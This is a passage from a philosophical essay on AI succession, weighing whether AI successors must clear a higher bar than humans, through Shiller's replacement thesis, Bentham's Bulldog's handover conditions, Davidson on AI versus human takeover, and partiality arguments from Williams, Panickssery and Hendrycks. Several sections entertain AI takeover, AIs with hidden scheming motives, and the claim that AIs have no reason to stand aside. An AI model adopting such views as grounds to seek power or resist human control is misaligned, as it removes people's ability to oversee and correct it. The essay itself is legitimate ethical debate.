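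Shiller concludes that once we can design such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. It resembles the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, among the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference whether the child is made of silicon.

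Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, and he leaves open whether refusing would be wrong. He doesn't defend forcing replacement on people, and he doesn't want anyone to die by suicide. Everyone would keep the right to have children, but each generation might be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

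This leaves out much of what people fear about AI succession, and it makes the argument depend heavily on premise 4. If most people wanted human descendants and felt the loss of them deeply, the harm to those people might not be comparatively small, and Shiller's principle would no longer support the thesis.

### From not harming to helping

Shiller expects most readers to accept a weaker principle, that we should not improve our own lives if doing so would harm future generations far more than it helps us. Most people think it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for our own profit, even though the people harmed might never have been born under a different policy. But many who accept a duty not to harm the future would deny that they have a duty to improve it. Shiller tries to show that there is no good place to draw a line between these two duties.

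Doing harm might be worse than allowing it, but Shiller finds this distinction highly suspect. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because it often coincides with the distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it, and neither of his principles mentions intentions.

Another possibility is that we must not lower anyone's well-being but need not raise it. This makes sense for people who already exist. But if our choice determines who will exist, it doesn't make any particular future person better or worse off. A duty not to lower well-being can then only be a duty not to choose the option with less total well-being, which is hard to distinguish from a duty to choose the option with more.

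The last possibility, which bears directly on status quo bias, is that history has a default course, and that we must not make it worse but need not improve it. Shiller replies, again in a footnote, that this may work when we can tell where history is heading regardless of what we do. But when the future depends on which action we take, as it does with replacement, he doubts that we can identify a default course.

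How we judge a choice between two policies can depend on which one is the default, even when the options are the same. Under hypothetical policy A, present people get 10 units of well-being and future people get 50. Under policy B, present people get 8 and future people get 90. If A is the default, choosing B means giving up 2 units so that future people gain 40, which sounds generous but optional. If B is the default, choosing A means taking 2 units for ourselves while future people lose 40, which sounds like the kind of harm that everyone condemns.

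People's choices can change with how the options are described. Bostrom and Ord recount an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about an imaginary disease that will kill 600 people. One group read that one programme would certainly save 200 people, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the one under which 400 people would certainly die.

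Even so, Shiller's doubt about the default course weakens the case for the higher bar less than it might seem to. Humans are in charge now, whatever the default course is, and someone can give that fact extra weight without believing that human rule would continue if nobody did anything. Shiller also needs a baseline, because his principle applies only when we would lose little, and a loss has to be measured against some alternative. If the alternative is a future in which AI makes existing people vastly richer while they stay in charge, making way for AIs looks like a greater loss.

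Shiller has a second argument for treating the two principles alike. Nearly every policy with large effects on the far future will make some things better and others worse. If only the harms counted, we would have to reject policies that were good on the whole, so the benefits must count for something. This is right, but it doesn't show that benefits and harms count equally. Someone who gave benefits half the weight of harms could still support any policy whose benefits were more than twice as large as its harms. This hardly matters for Shiller's purposes, because he has very large benefits in mind. It would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to accept an AI successor only slightly better than us.

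### The luck that Shiller doubts

Shiller reasons most like Bostrom and Ord when he answers the objection that imperfection is good for us. A life without obstacles might be shallow, and overcoming a limit we set ourselves may add less to our lives than overcoming one imposed from outside. Shiller grants much of this, but he finds it extremely unlikely that we have "lucked into" just the right amounts of misery and hardship. It would be just as strange if the human lifespan happened to be the best one for an intelligent creature. We don't consider ourselves lucky to be susceptible to cancer, and nobody teaches their children to waste money so that they will value financial security more later. If some hardship improves a life, the designers of artificial creatures could include the right amount.

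The argument about coincidence shows that human life could probably be better, but that is equally a reason to improve humans. Shiller replies that our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, that genes and environment interact in very complicated ways, and that starting from scratch will probably be easier. He also says that AI is advancing much faster than our ability to cure emotional troubles, and AI's progress since 2017 has strengthened that comparison. Even perfected humans would need food and space, and he thinks artificial creatures could do more with the same planet.

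The reversal test cannot support these claims, which are about engineering and resources. Someone who wants much better humans but no AI successors can easily answer the question of luck, because they don't believe the present is best.

Others object that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could differ from each other far more than humans do, and that humans have been terrible for natural diversity anyway. If the species itself has value, we could keep small communities of humans. He considers it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth too, because wild animals suffer so much. Many readers will take that as evidence against his premises. He accepts that his argument can be read in this way, as a reason for sceptics to reject an assumption, and suggests where they might start:

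- They could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have done so. Shiller calls this very reasonable, especially the doubt about knowledge, but it leaves the moral question unanswered if the doubt is ever resolved.
- They could say that humans have some value that nothing else could replace. Shiller can think of naturalness, meaning that undirected forces produced us, but finds it arbitrary to make so much of it.
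- They could hold that we owe future generations very little, which he regards as an extreme view with few supporters.

A reader could accept this whole argument and still hold AIs to a higher standard than humans, because the thesis concerns creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours. In the earlier example, where the human-led future was worth 100, someone who requires an AI successor to be worth at least 160 could still accept one worth 200. Shiller's further claim that nothing weighty justifies our preference for keeping humans around does threaten the higher bar. If that claim is true, a bar of 160 has no more support than one of 101.

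### An AI civilization or an empty universe

Some utilitarians, who think we should bring about as much well-being as possible, reach a similar view by asking what would be left if humans lost. If an asteroid killed everyone, there might never be another civilization on Earth, and all the good that later generations could have done or enjoyed would be lost. This is why many utilitarians care so much about reducing the risk of extinction even slightly. But if AIs took over, there would still be a civilization, which might spread through the galaxy and contain enormous numbers of thinking beings with lives of their own.

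Suppose a human-led future is worth 100 and an empty universe is worth 0. A 1% risk of extinction by asteroid then lowers expected value by 1. Leaving aside the harm done in the takeover itself, a 1% risk of AI takeover lowers expected value by only 0.2 if the AI civilization would be worth 80. The risk makes no difference if that civilization would be worth 100, and it raises expected value by 0.2 if the civilization would be worth 120. Someone who thinks an AI takeover would be as great a loss as the asteroid is in effect valuing the AI civilization at zero.

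People who give an AI civilization no value may think that AIs will feel nothing, or will fill the universe with suffering or something pointless. This is a disagreement about expected value, and it doesn't require a higher bar for AIs. Impartialists reply that people usually assume these outcomes without arguing for them. A mind whose goals look silly to us could still enjoy achieving them, as someone may take real pleasure in a luxury watch. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and in our own ancestors, so it may not be very rare. AIs that learn from human writing will probably pick up many human ideas about what matters. These points don't show that an AI civilization would be worth as much as ours, but they do show that we shouldn't assume by default that its value is zero. Later disputes about the figures depend largely on how alien AI values would be.

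If the AI civilization really would be worth 100, someone might still judge a takeover from any of three moral outlooks, which support very different bars.

A total utilitarian, who adds up all the well-being there will ever be, has no reason to hold AI successors to a higher standard than humans, because the total is the same whoever has the well-being. On this view, work on making AIs share human preferences has no obvious value for the long run unless it makes future minds more likely to be conscious or to live well.

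Someone who wants to preserve the human species for its own sake has a clear reason to oppose human extinction caused by AIs. They might accept a century's delay in curing ageing, during which billions of people would die, to slightly reduce the chance of extinction. Critics call this speciesist because it gives a group special importance for being that group, beyond the interests of its members. But this outlook supports the higher bar less than its critics and supporters tend to assume, because AI succession need not involve extinction. A few million humans living comfortably under AI rule would preserve the species, and so would Shiller's small communities.

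Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would object to being killed by AIs, and would be just as sorry to die of old age because AI came too late to help. They could support a handover that was bad for the species if it gave existing people long and happy lives. They might require AI successors to be much better than humans to justify a violent takeover, but no better than humans if the handover treated existing people generously.

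The impartial argument also includes a comparison between AI succession and ordinary generational turnover. Within about a century and a half, everyone now alive will probably have died and different people will be running the world. We don't regard this as the end of everything valuable. The comparison isn't exact, because generational turnover keeps the species going. But people who object only to AI successors have to explain why continuity of species matters so much when continuity of persons doesn't.

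### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

Bentham's Bulldog, whom Forethought identifies as its former visiting scholar Matthew Adelstein, also compares AIs with future generations, but for a different purpose. People expect their descendants to disagree with them about morality. Most would still refuse to lock in today's values, and they are right to, as we can see by imagining that the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs. Bentham's Bulldog argues that human values will drift a long way over the centuries even if humans stay in charge, so an AI-led future has no special disadvantage just because its values would be unfamiliar. We should ask instead whether values will change through careful thought or through whatever happens to spread.

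According to Bentham's Bulldog, a handover to AI "must only beat the alternative", not lead to a perfect world. This usefully corrects a common objection, which compares an AI-led future with the present instead of with the human-led future that would otherwise follow.

He expects the alternative to be poor. Almost every past society practised some form of oppression that we now condemn, and it would be very suspicious if ours were the first to make no serious moral mistakes. This reasoning is also close to Bostrom and Ord's, since it relies on our having no special reason to think the errors stop with us. He suspects that we badly neglect the suffering of wild animals and might come to neglect digital minds, which could greatly outnumber us. He thinks good advice from AIs would not be enough, because people tend to ignore moral advice that goes against what they want. He compares a human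 veto over wise AIs to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

Bentham's Bulldog makes a rough guess at how much is at stake. If there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion, he thinks reflective AIs would probably discover them and produce a nearly ideal world. If there are none, the AIs could find a compromise between reasonable moral views, which he guesses would be worth less than a tenth of the ideal. Without a handover, he expects a world that nobody steers towards any moral aim, and he guesses it would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise.

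On the scale where the human-led future is worth 100, that puts the compromise above 1,000 and the ideal above 10,000. A 2% chance of the ideal, with nothing otherwise, would then be worth at least 200, which is more than even the demanding bar of 160. If these guesses are anywhere near correct, it hardly matters whether someone has a human preference of 40 or none. If they are far too generous to AIs, as many opponents would say, the argument for a handover fails even without a higher bar. The bar matters only when the two futures are fairly close in value, and Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think they are.

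### Are his conditions a higher bar?

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing most critical decisions to AI, and he does not want a handover soon or to just any AI. The last column gives a rough judgement of whether humans would meet each condition.

| Condition | What AIs would have to show | Would human rulers meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that they have no hidden, scheming motives | Not reliably, and nobody can inspect their minds |
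| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth and a willingness to change their minds | Seldom |
| No lock-in | Openness to revising their values over time | Partly, though some harmful institutions have lasted for centuries |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Mostly, and better than present AIs |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority to humans | No, since in the reversed case they would have to far surpass the AIs |
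| Testing | Success with smaller decisions, then a period of advising on larger ones | Partly, since they have a long record that includes many disasters |

Human rulers would fail several of these tests. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson goes further and argues that AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does, because evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty while AI developers try to reward kindness. He also thinks a human who seized power would probably be worse than average, and might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that seized power would be worse than the average AI too, since its training would have failed in some important way, and AI values are harder to predict than human ones. Davidson still leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

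However, Davidson compares AIs with a human dictator or a small group, not with human civilization under courts, elections and a free press. Few people would let a would-be dictator pass the test either. Davidson also points out that companies may increasingly train AIs by rewarding success at automated tasks, which would make them productive but not necessarily kind. So his argument gives us good reason to raise the standard for powerful humans, but little reason to lower it for AIs.

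Whether the six conditions amount to a higher bar depends on what they are for. Suppose human rule is worth 100, a handover to well-motivated AIs would be worth 150, and a handover to badly motivated ones would be worth nothing. If there is a 60% chance that the AIs are well motivated, the handover has an expected value of 90 and we should refuse it. If tests raise that chance to 90%, the expected value rises to 135 and we should accept. Someone who insists on the tests is therefore checking whether the AIs clear the ordinary bar, not demanding that they clear it by a margin.

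Some of the conditions require more than this. Bentham's Bulldog says he expects an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude to make high-stakes decisions better than people would, even if AIs never solve ethics. But he still wants AIs to show immense cognitive superiority first. So he would apparently reject some AIs he expects to rule better than humans, which looks very much like a higher bar.

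His own guesses about value can explain strict conditions without any preference for humans or for incumbents. If the ideal future is worth 10,000, then waiting until the chance of reaching it rises from 50% to 90% adds 4,000 units of expected value, and a few decades of mediocre human rule are a small loss by comparison. The early AIs might well be better than humans but much worse than the AIs that we could hand over to later. This explanation assumes that we can wait safely, and the essay mostly leaves aside the timing of a handover.

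The condition on philosophical aptitude is more troublesome, because we may not be able to tell whether an AI meets it. In a later essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified, and says that success is reasonably likely but not guaranteed. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. That might work for AIs slightly better than the philosophers, but it is less obvious how they would judge one far beyond them. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him on Forethought's podcast, doubted that having AIs repeatedly evaluate their own philosophy would work as well as it needs to.

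If nobody can ever verify that an AI is good enough, demanding verification excludes every AI, however good, and has the same effect as an infinitely large incumbency premium. Defenders of that demand should ask whether they would also make it of humans if AIs were already in charge. Nobody has verified the moral judgement of human civilization, so the same demand would prevent humans from ever taking over from AIs.

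Readers of the essay on Forethought's site raised a different problem. Companies and governments can rewrite an AI's mind, so a company might build virtuous AIs, wait for society to hand them power, and then change them to serve its own interests. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs under a corporation's influence would presumably not be virtuous, and that he supports only the good kind of handover. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the AIs might be entirely virtuous when they receive power and be changed later. It would help to add a seventh condition, that nobody can secretly alter the AIs after the handover. Human officials can be bribed or threatened, but no one can rewrite all of them overnight, so here it is fair to ask AIs for a safeguard we have never asked of people.

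### From no impartial reason to status quo bias

Even if nobody can give an impartial reason for holding AIs to a higher bar, it doesn't follow that people who do so have status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. The lack of an impartial justification doesn't show that people hold the preference for that reason, and it shows that the preference is inappropriate only if impartial reasons are the only good ones.

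As the earlier calculations showed, someone who favours humans would demand a smaller margin from a human successor than from an AI one, and so would someone who distrusts the forecasts about AIs. Only someone who favours incumbents would demand the same margin from both, and only that person may have status quo bias. The first person may be wrong about whether humans deserve special weight, and the second may be wrong about what AIs will be like.

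Shiller accuses his opponents of favouritism rather than status quo bias. He says that attachment to our own existence leads to well-known biases in favour of our own sex, subculture, race or species. People can favour their own group without favouring the status quo. For example, someone who wants to restore a racial hierarchy that was abolished long ago wants a great deal to change. Their view is wrong because race doesn't justify the treatment they have in mind, and we would not discover this by asking whether they favour incumbents.

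So the reversal test cannot show that a consistent preference for humans is a mistake. To show that, opponents need to argue that species is as irrelevant as race, at least between beings with equally rich lives. Defenders can reply that preferring one's own kind is sometimes legitimate, as it seems to be within families. If they are right, the preference is neither a bias nor an error. Otherwise it is a moral error, and pointing out that humans are currently in charge does not correct it.

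Grief at a change also counts among its consequences. An opponent of succession might say that people would be miserable for generations after losing control of their future. Shiller sees no reason why the last humans would have to feel despair. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people generally overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last, which suggests that the opponent's forecast is too gloomy. This evidence doesn't help us judge how much the loss would matter if nobody minded it.

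Status quo bias may still affect estimates of a future's value, even among people who have no incumbency premium when asked directly. Humans kill tens of billions of farmed animals every year, and most people would not deduct much for this when valuing a human-led future. But if a long-established AI civilization treated animals well, and a party of humans proposed to take over and build factory farms on today's scale, many people would count that heavily against the humans. If so, their estimate for the human-led future depends on whether its faults are familiar, and they should correct it before asking how much better an AI successor would need to be.

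## The case for partiality towards humans

Some people who oppose AI succession accept that an AI-led future could be at least as good as a human-led one, but they want the human one because it is theirs. This is partiality, which means giving extra weight to some people's good because of one's relationship to them. Hardly anyone blames parents for feeding their own children before a stranger's, and the parents don't have to believe that their children are better. If humans may favour humanity in the same way, some preference for humans is legitimate, and critics are wrong to dismiss it as speciesist prejudice.

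### Important to us

In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture mostly about animals, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) defends partiality towards humans. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant, so he rejects the old belief that they matter to the universe, whether as its finest creatures or as its fallen ones. In his view, humans are important to us, so someone can put them first without claiming that they matter more than other creatures in any absolute sense.

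Critics answer that "it's a human being" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that few racists relied on the bare fact of race. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they excluded. People who say "it's a human being" don't seem to need any such support. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever or self-aware they are. Williams admits that this doesn't prove our attitude is free of prejudice, and a critic could say it shows how deep the prejudice goes.

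He also argues that the critics are in no better position. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer would replace species membership with features such as self-awareness and rationality, and would check each individual for them. Why should these features count if being human doesn't? We may prize them because our way of life depends on them, but our way of life also depends on the idea of a human being. Or we may think that a world containing them is better, but that relies on the cosmic point of view again.

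Singer holds that suffering is what ultimately matters, and many utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who takes in all suffering equally. Williams points out that anyone who shared this observer's awareness, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. He concludes that caring selectively is a condition of our sanity. This is a good reply to people who tell us to feel all suffering equally, but it is weaker against people who only want us to judge it equally, since a hospital manager can allocate beds fairly without feeling every patient's pain. The argument also leaves out joy, and an observer who took in all the world's joy as well as its suffering might be less inclined to destroy the planet.

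### Benevolent aliens

Williams ends the lecture by imagining visitors from space. In one version, the aliens are fairly good-looking, benevolent and reasonable, and they have been much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes instability, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, our cultural peculiarities. Some humans, probably including the utilitarians, would collaborate, while others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity".

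The resisters would be making an ethical appeal to loyalty, much as a small people does when a larger one threatens to absorb it. Williams thinks we already rely on loyalty to our species whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We rarely notice this because no other creature on Earth can make the same appeal for its own species.

He then supposes that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history well, decide that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Humans who judge only by principles they share with the aliens might have to agree, though Williams doesn't say that the aliens would be right. If those humans hesitated, they couldn't be sure their reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

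The aliens' two plans correspond roughly to AI succession with and without human survival. However, people could oppose either plan for reasons other than loyalty to the species. They could oppose the plan to remove us in self-defence, as with the alien fleet discussed earlier, and the other because a community may have a right to run its own affairs even if outsiders would run them better. If humans arrived to manage an unruly alien civilization for its own good, many of us would side with the aliens who resisted. We would be defending self-government, a principle that would equally protect an established AI civilization from humans. Only people who would support the resisters on Earth but not the alien ones are being loyal to humanity.

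### Replacing a family

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes AI succession because she prefers her own kind, a preference she attributes to biology. She compares humanity to a family. She prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and she would not sterilize or kill them so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

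The killing and sterilization make this comparison more persuasive than it should be, because they would be wrong even if the victims were strangers. But a case without them is almost as persuasive. Suppose a hospital lets new parents exchange their baby for a healthier, more cheerful one whose own parents are happy to swap. Nearly all parents would refuse, even though nobody would be hurt.

Panickssery would accept very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as in our evolution from chimps. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She also thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor if human extinction were almost inevitable.

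One reader of her post replied that they too had a hardwired preference, for hurting people who vigorously oppose them, and that they worked hard to suppress it. Another answered that some impulses sabotage our other goals while others barely interfere with them. A third reply said that favouring humans could do great harm if it left no room for AIs that can feel. The first reader is right that being hardwired doesn't justify a preference. But most parents still endorse their love for their children after thinking about it, and partialists can say that they endorse their loyalty to humans in the same way.

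*Alignment and succession*, a 2026 post on the blog No Set Gauge, recommends "territoriality", the view that people may have goals simply because they have them, and needn't apologize if something else could make better use of their atoms. The post also describes someone who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that have more of everything people say they like about forests. Nobody can list everything they value about a forest, let alone about love, so a replacement that did better on every listed item might still lose something important. One reader replied with a description of a forest that really would be better, with climbable trees the size of redwoods, fireflies and no ticks. This is a fair reply to the parable, which is about mistakes in judging value, but it doesn't refute territoriality, because people might be entitled to keep their own goals even when they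 know the alternative is better.

### A formula for partiality

The most detailed recent theory comes from Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. On his view, an agent should judge an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, with each individual weighted by their connectedness to the agent:

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of individual i, and c(i) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how connected they are to the agent. An egoist sets c to 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it to 1 for everyone. Hendrycks thinks the right weights are between these two. A child carries part of a parent's history and values, so a parent who cares for the child is partly caring for their extended self.

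He treats an agent's identity as a collection of pieces of information, such as memories, values and projects. In the simplest version of the theory, everyone who carries a piece gets equal credit for it, so a memory that two people have counts half for each. Communities have identities too, made up of laws, civic memory, trust and local history. A mayor of Chicago who sold the city's parks to buy a computer capable of enormous bliss would betray the office, even if total wellbeing rose, because the computer has no connection with the city.

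Because carriers divide the credit, the sum of c over everyone is the fraction of the community's identity that survives, however many carriers there are. If everyone in some future has the same wellbeing w, then S is that fraction times w. Suppose a human-led future would preserve 80% of our identity and an AI-led one 20%, with w at 10 in both. S is then 8 for the human-led future and 2 for the AI-led one. The AIs would each need a wellbeing of 40 to match the humans, and another trillion AIs at 10 would add nothing unless they preserved more of our identity. Hendrycks uses this to resist the utilitarian argument for replacing humans with vast numbers of barely happy AIs.

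*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, recommends the theory as an alternative to utilitarianism and describes utilitarians at AI companies as an insider threat. It cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior.

### Two loyal judges

A reason is agent-relative if it depends on who has it. If two parents each have a child on a sinking boat, each has a reason to save their own child first, and neither is mistaken about which child is better. A reason to prevent pain is usually agent-neutral, meaning everyone has it. Panickssery makes only an agent-relative claim. She told her readers that she values her family more than theirs, but that it would be weird to say they should also value hers more.

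The answer to the reversed case therefore depends on who is judging. Someone who favours humans but not incumbents will want humans to replace an established AI civilization of equal value. An AI that favours AIs in the same way will want the AIs to stay in charge. Neither has status quo bias, because each would favour the same side whichever was in charge.

People can easily mistake this loyalty for status quo bias, because the judges we can ask in practice belong to the civilization in charge. An observer who visited both a human-run and an AI-run civilization would find the incumbent defended in each, since loyal humans would defend human rule and loyal AIs would defend AI rule.

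A judge with no ties to either side would have no such reason to favor humans. So partiality can't show that AI succession would be bad from everyone's point of view. At most, it shows that humans may resist it. It also gives AIs no reason to stand aside. A reader of *Alignment and succession* asked why AIs shouldn't also be territorial over everything they can reach. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) predicts with high confidence that superintelligent AIs will put their own needs above ours.

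Partialists could propose a rule for both sides, such as that each may defend what it has but not take what the other has. But this rule is agent-neutral and would also forbid humans from taking over an AI civilization, so anyone who adopts it is favoring incumbents rather than humans. If partialists instead say that even AIs ought to prefer a human future, they need to show that human futures are better, which is a claim about expected value rather than loyalty.

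### From family to species

People know their families, but have never met most humans alive today, let alone those who might live 10,000 years from now. One reader of *Alignment and succession* felt no more attachment to humans that far in the future than to an AI civilization, and regarded neither as "us".

A partialist might reply that love passes down a chain. A mother cares about her daughter, who will care about her own children, and so on. Panickssery says she values every organism in the chain, not just for its capacity to produce the next. But concern of this kind probably weakens with each generation. Hendrycks expects connectedness to decay because information degrades as it passes from one carrier to the next. If it fell by 20% per generation, it would be about 1% of its original level after 20 generations, or roughly five centuries. This is a problem for anyone defending the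 higher bar, because most of the value at stake in AI succession lies in the distant future.

Williams avoids this problem because his argument doesn't depend on closeness. We rescue strangers from fires because they are human, and he compares the resisters to Basques defending their identity, not to parents defending a child. A nation or a people seems a better model than a family for loyalty to a species, though it is also more controversial.

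### Race and nation

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that species membership has no moral weight in itself. It proposes a Difference Test: anyone who gives one being more moral consideration than another must point to a relevant difference between them or be suspected of bias. This puts the burden of proof on the person who discriminates, much as the reversal test puts it on the person who refuses change. Some possible AIs would reason, rejoice and suffer as we do, and Schwitzgebel and Garza see no relevant difference between those AIs and us.

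They consider the objection that we owe most to our families, less to our neighbours and perhaps nothing to beings outside our species. In reply, they imagine a society in which some people have artificial brains and neither they nor their friends know it. It would be a cruel mistake to demote these people after finding out. Many readers will agree, although *Substratism*, a preprint based on five preregistered studies, reports that people grant AIs little moral concern even when told the AIs are indistinguishable from humans.

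A partialist can accept most of this argument. Schwitzgebel and Garza count social relationships among the relevant differences, so they leave room for favouring the people one shares a life with. Equal moral status is also compatible with partiality. Parents buy shoes for their own children and not for a neighbour's, even though all the children have the same rights. The example of people with artificial brains is a problem only for someone whose loyalty is to *Homo sapiens* as such, because those people share everything else with us.

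The comparison with racism is harder to answer for AIs than for animals. Williams relies on the fact that animals can't ask for a justification, so the only question is how we should treat them. A white man who thought that was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced. But AIs can ask, and Williams accepts that intelligent visitors would raise an entirely new kind of question. If an AI with a mind like ours asks why it may not take part in government, "because you aren't human" may be no more acceptable to it than "because you aren't white" was to the people who were told that.

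In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against Savulescu, whose objections include that species membership is arbitrary and that Williams relies on internalism about reasons. Internalism is the disputed view that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. Internalism alone can't distinguish loyalty to humans from racism, because committed racists care about race.

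A more promising approach is to look at what people use their loyalty for. Most of us accept that a government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, and that a minority may work to keep its language alive. We don't accept that one nation may rule another or that a racial majority may stop others from voting. By the same standard, loyalty may entitle humans to stay in charge of human affairs. It is a much weaker justification for ruling over AIs with the same moral status as humans, which keeping humans in charge of the whole future could involve.

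Williams also observes that many people oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. On that view, group loyalty among humans would become easier to defend as AIs became more powerful. In the reversed case, where AIs are the incumbents, the humans could appeal to group loyalty more easily than the AIs could.

Hendrycks's view has a separate problem with race, because it bases concern on shared information. Bentham's Bulldog objects in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* (2026) that people would then have slightly more reason to care about those who share their skin or eye colour. Hendrycks calls the reasons that come from race negligible, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks there should be none. He adds that if a stranger's child happened to be more like you than your own child is, the theory would imply that you should save the stranger's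 child. Hendrycks could answer that years of shared life will usually outweigh a chance resemblance, but similarity doesn't seem to be why parents love their children.

### AIs as kin

If shared history matters more than biology, some AIs might count as family. *Should The Future Be Human?* includes an optimistic story in which future AIs are a lot like humans, only smarter, and the essay is open to either side depending on which story comes true. A reader of *Alignment and succession* imagines someone who knows a compassionate, poetic AI and chooses it as a descendant instead of having children.

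Panickssery concedes that it might be fine for her family's descendants to come out of a very fast computer simulation of their evolution, provided everyone in it lived an equally real life. So she cares more about descent than about having a biological body. AIs that learned from human writing have inherited our culture, but they are not our descendants in her sense. Adoption shows that a family doesn't require descent either, but adoptive parents choose and raise their child. A few engineers might have that relationship with an AI, but most people had no part in making it.

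Hendrycks gives each AI very little credit for general knowledge that millions of other models share. He considers a model that serves everyone in the same generic way to be a moral stranger with immense power. He wants AIs to build a private history with particular people, and would restrict their autonomy until they become part of society.

His formula can give AI successors a higher score as a group, however, because together they might preserve most of our recorded history, literature and science. Suppose an AI-led future preserved 60% of our identity, with everyone's wellbeing at 20. It would score 12, against 8 for the human-led future in the earlier example, so the theory would favour replacement. Hendrycks predicts that a sea of generic AIs would share almost none of our history or projects, but this could turn out to be false.

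### How large a loss partiality can justify

Even devoted parents don't think their child outweighs everything else. Hendrycks defends a parent who saves their own child from a fire instead of two strangers. Few people would defend the parent if the alternative were to save two million.

Partialists have said little about where the limit is. Panickssery would prefer our actual descendants to spread across the planets, even if this took longer and produced less total value, but she doesn't say how much less. Hendrycks gives what he calls illustrative numbers in an appendix. Bentham's Bulldog points out that, by those numbers, you count about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger, so your enjoyment of one meal would matter more than feeding everyone in India.

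Suppose a human-led future is worth 100. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a handover to AI successors might be worth roughly 10,000 in the best case. A preference for humans worth 40 on this scale doesn't justify refusing that handover. To refuse it, a partialist would have to give human value at least 100 times as much weight as the successors' value. People might give that much extra weight to a son or daughter, but it is much harder to defend for a whole species.

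Someone who is partial to human beings has a reason to support AI rule if humans would live much better under it. Similarly, parents who can't look after a child sometimes give the child, out of love, to people who can. Panickssery's example involves killing and sterilizing her family, so it supports a high bar for replacing humans altogether but has little bearing on a world in which they flourish without being in charge. The resisters in *The Human Prejudice* are loyal instead to a way of life, which they would keep even if the aliens could make them better off.

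Those who favour humans might also be satisfied with a share of the future, just as parents can want a good home for their child without wanting every house in the street. A commentary in AI Frontiers discusses a compromise described by Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman, in which AIs with a huge capacity for wellbeing receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. The commentary compares this to life in a terrarium and expresses doubt that utilitarians would put humans first if they had to choose.

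A reader of Panickssery's post suggested that people with ordinary values should have everything within a billion light years and that people with cosmic ambitions should have the rest. Another reader replied that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about for someone else's small chance of utopia. The risk seems a bigger problem than the size of each share. People loyal to humanity could accept giving up most of the universe if their own share were secure, but AIs powerful enough to hold the rest could probably take that share too.

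### What creators owe

Loyalty may also give humans reasons to favour AIs. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if we make beings with minds like ours, we will probably owe them more than we owe human strangers. They imagine a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the owner to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday so that they can buy a boat. The couple say that they would never have had him if they had expected to pay for longer, but that does not entitle them to end his life.

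The makers of an AI may have more responsibility than parents, because they may be able to choose its character and its usual level of happiness. If the AI lives in a simulated world, its makers are more like gods. Partialists can't easily dismiss this responsibility, since they believe that relationships create special reasons, and creating someone establishes a close relationship.

The makers of AIs could avoid a special duty to them by not making AIs with moral status, and Schwitzgebel and Garza themselves advise against designing AIs whose moral status is unclear. Partialists can also say that only the makers have this duty. Schwitzgebel and Garza extend it to buyers and to people who knowingly accept policies that harm AIs, but a farmer who has never used AI may still owe it no more than they owe any other stranger.

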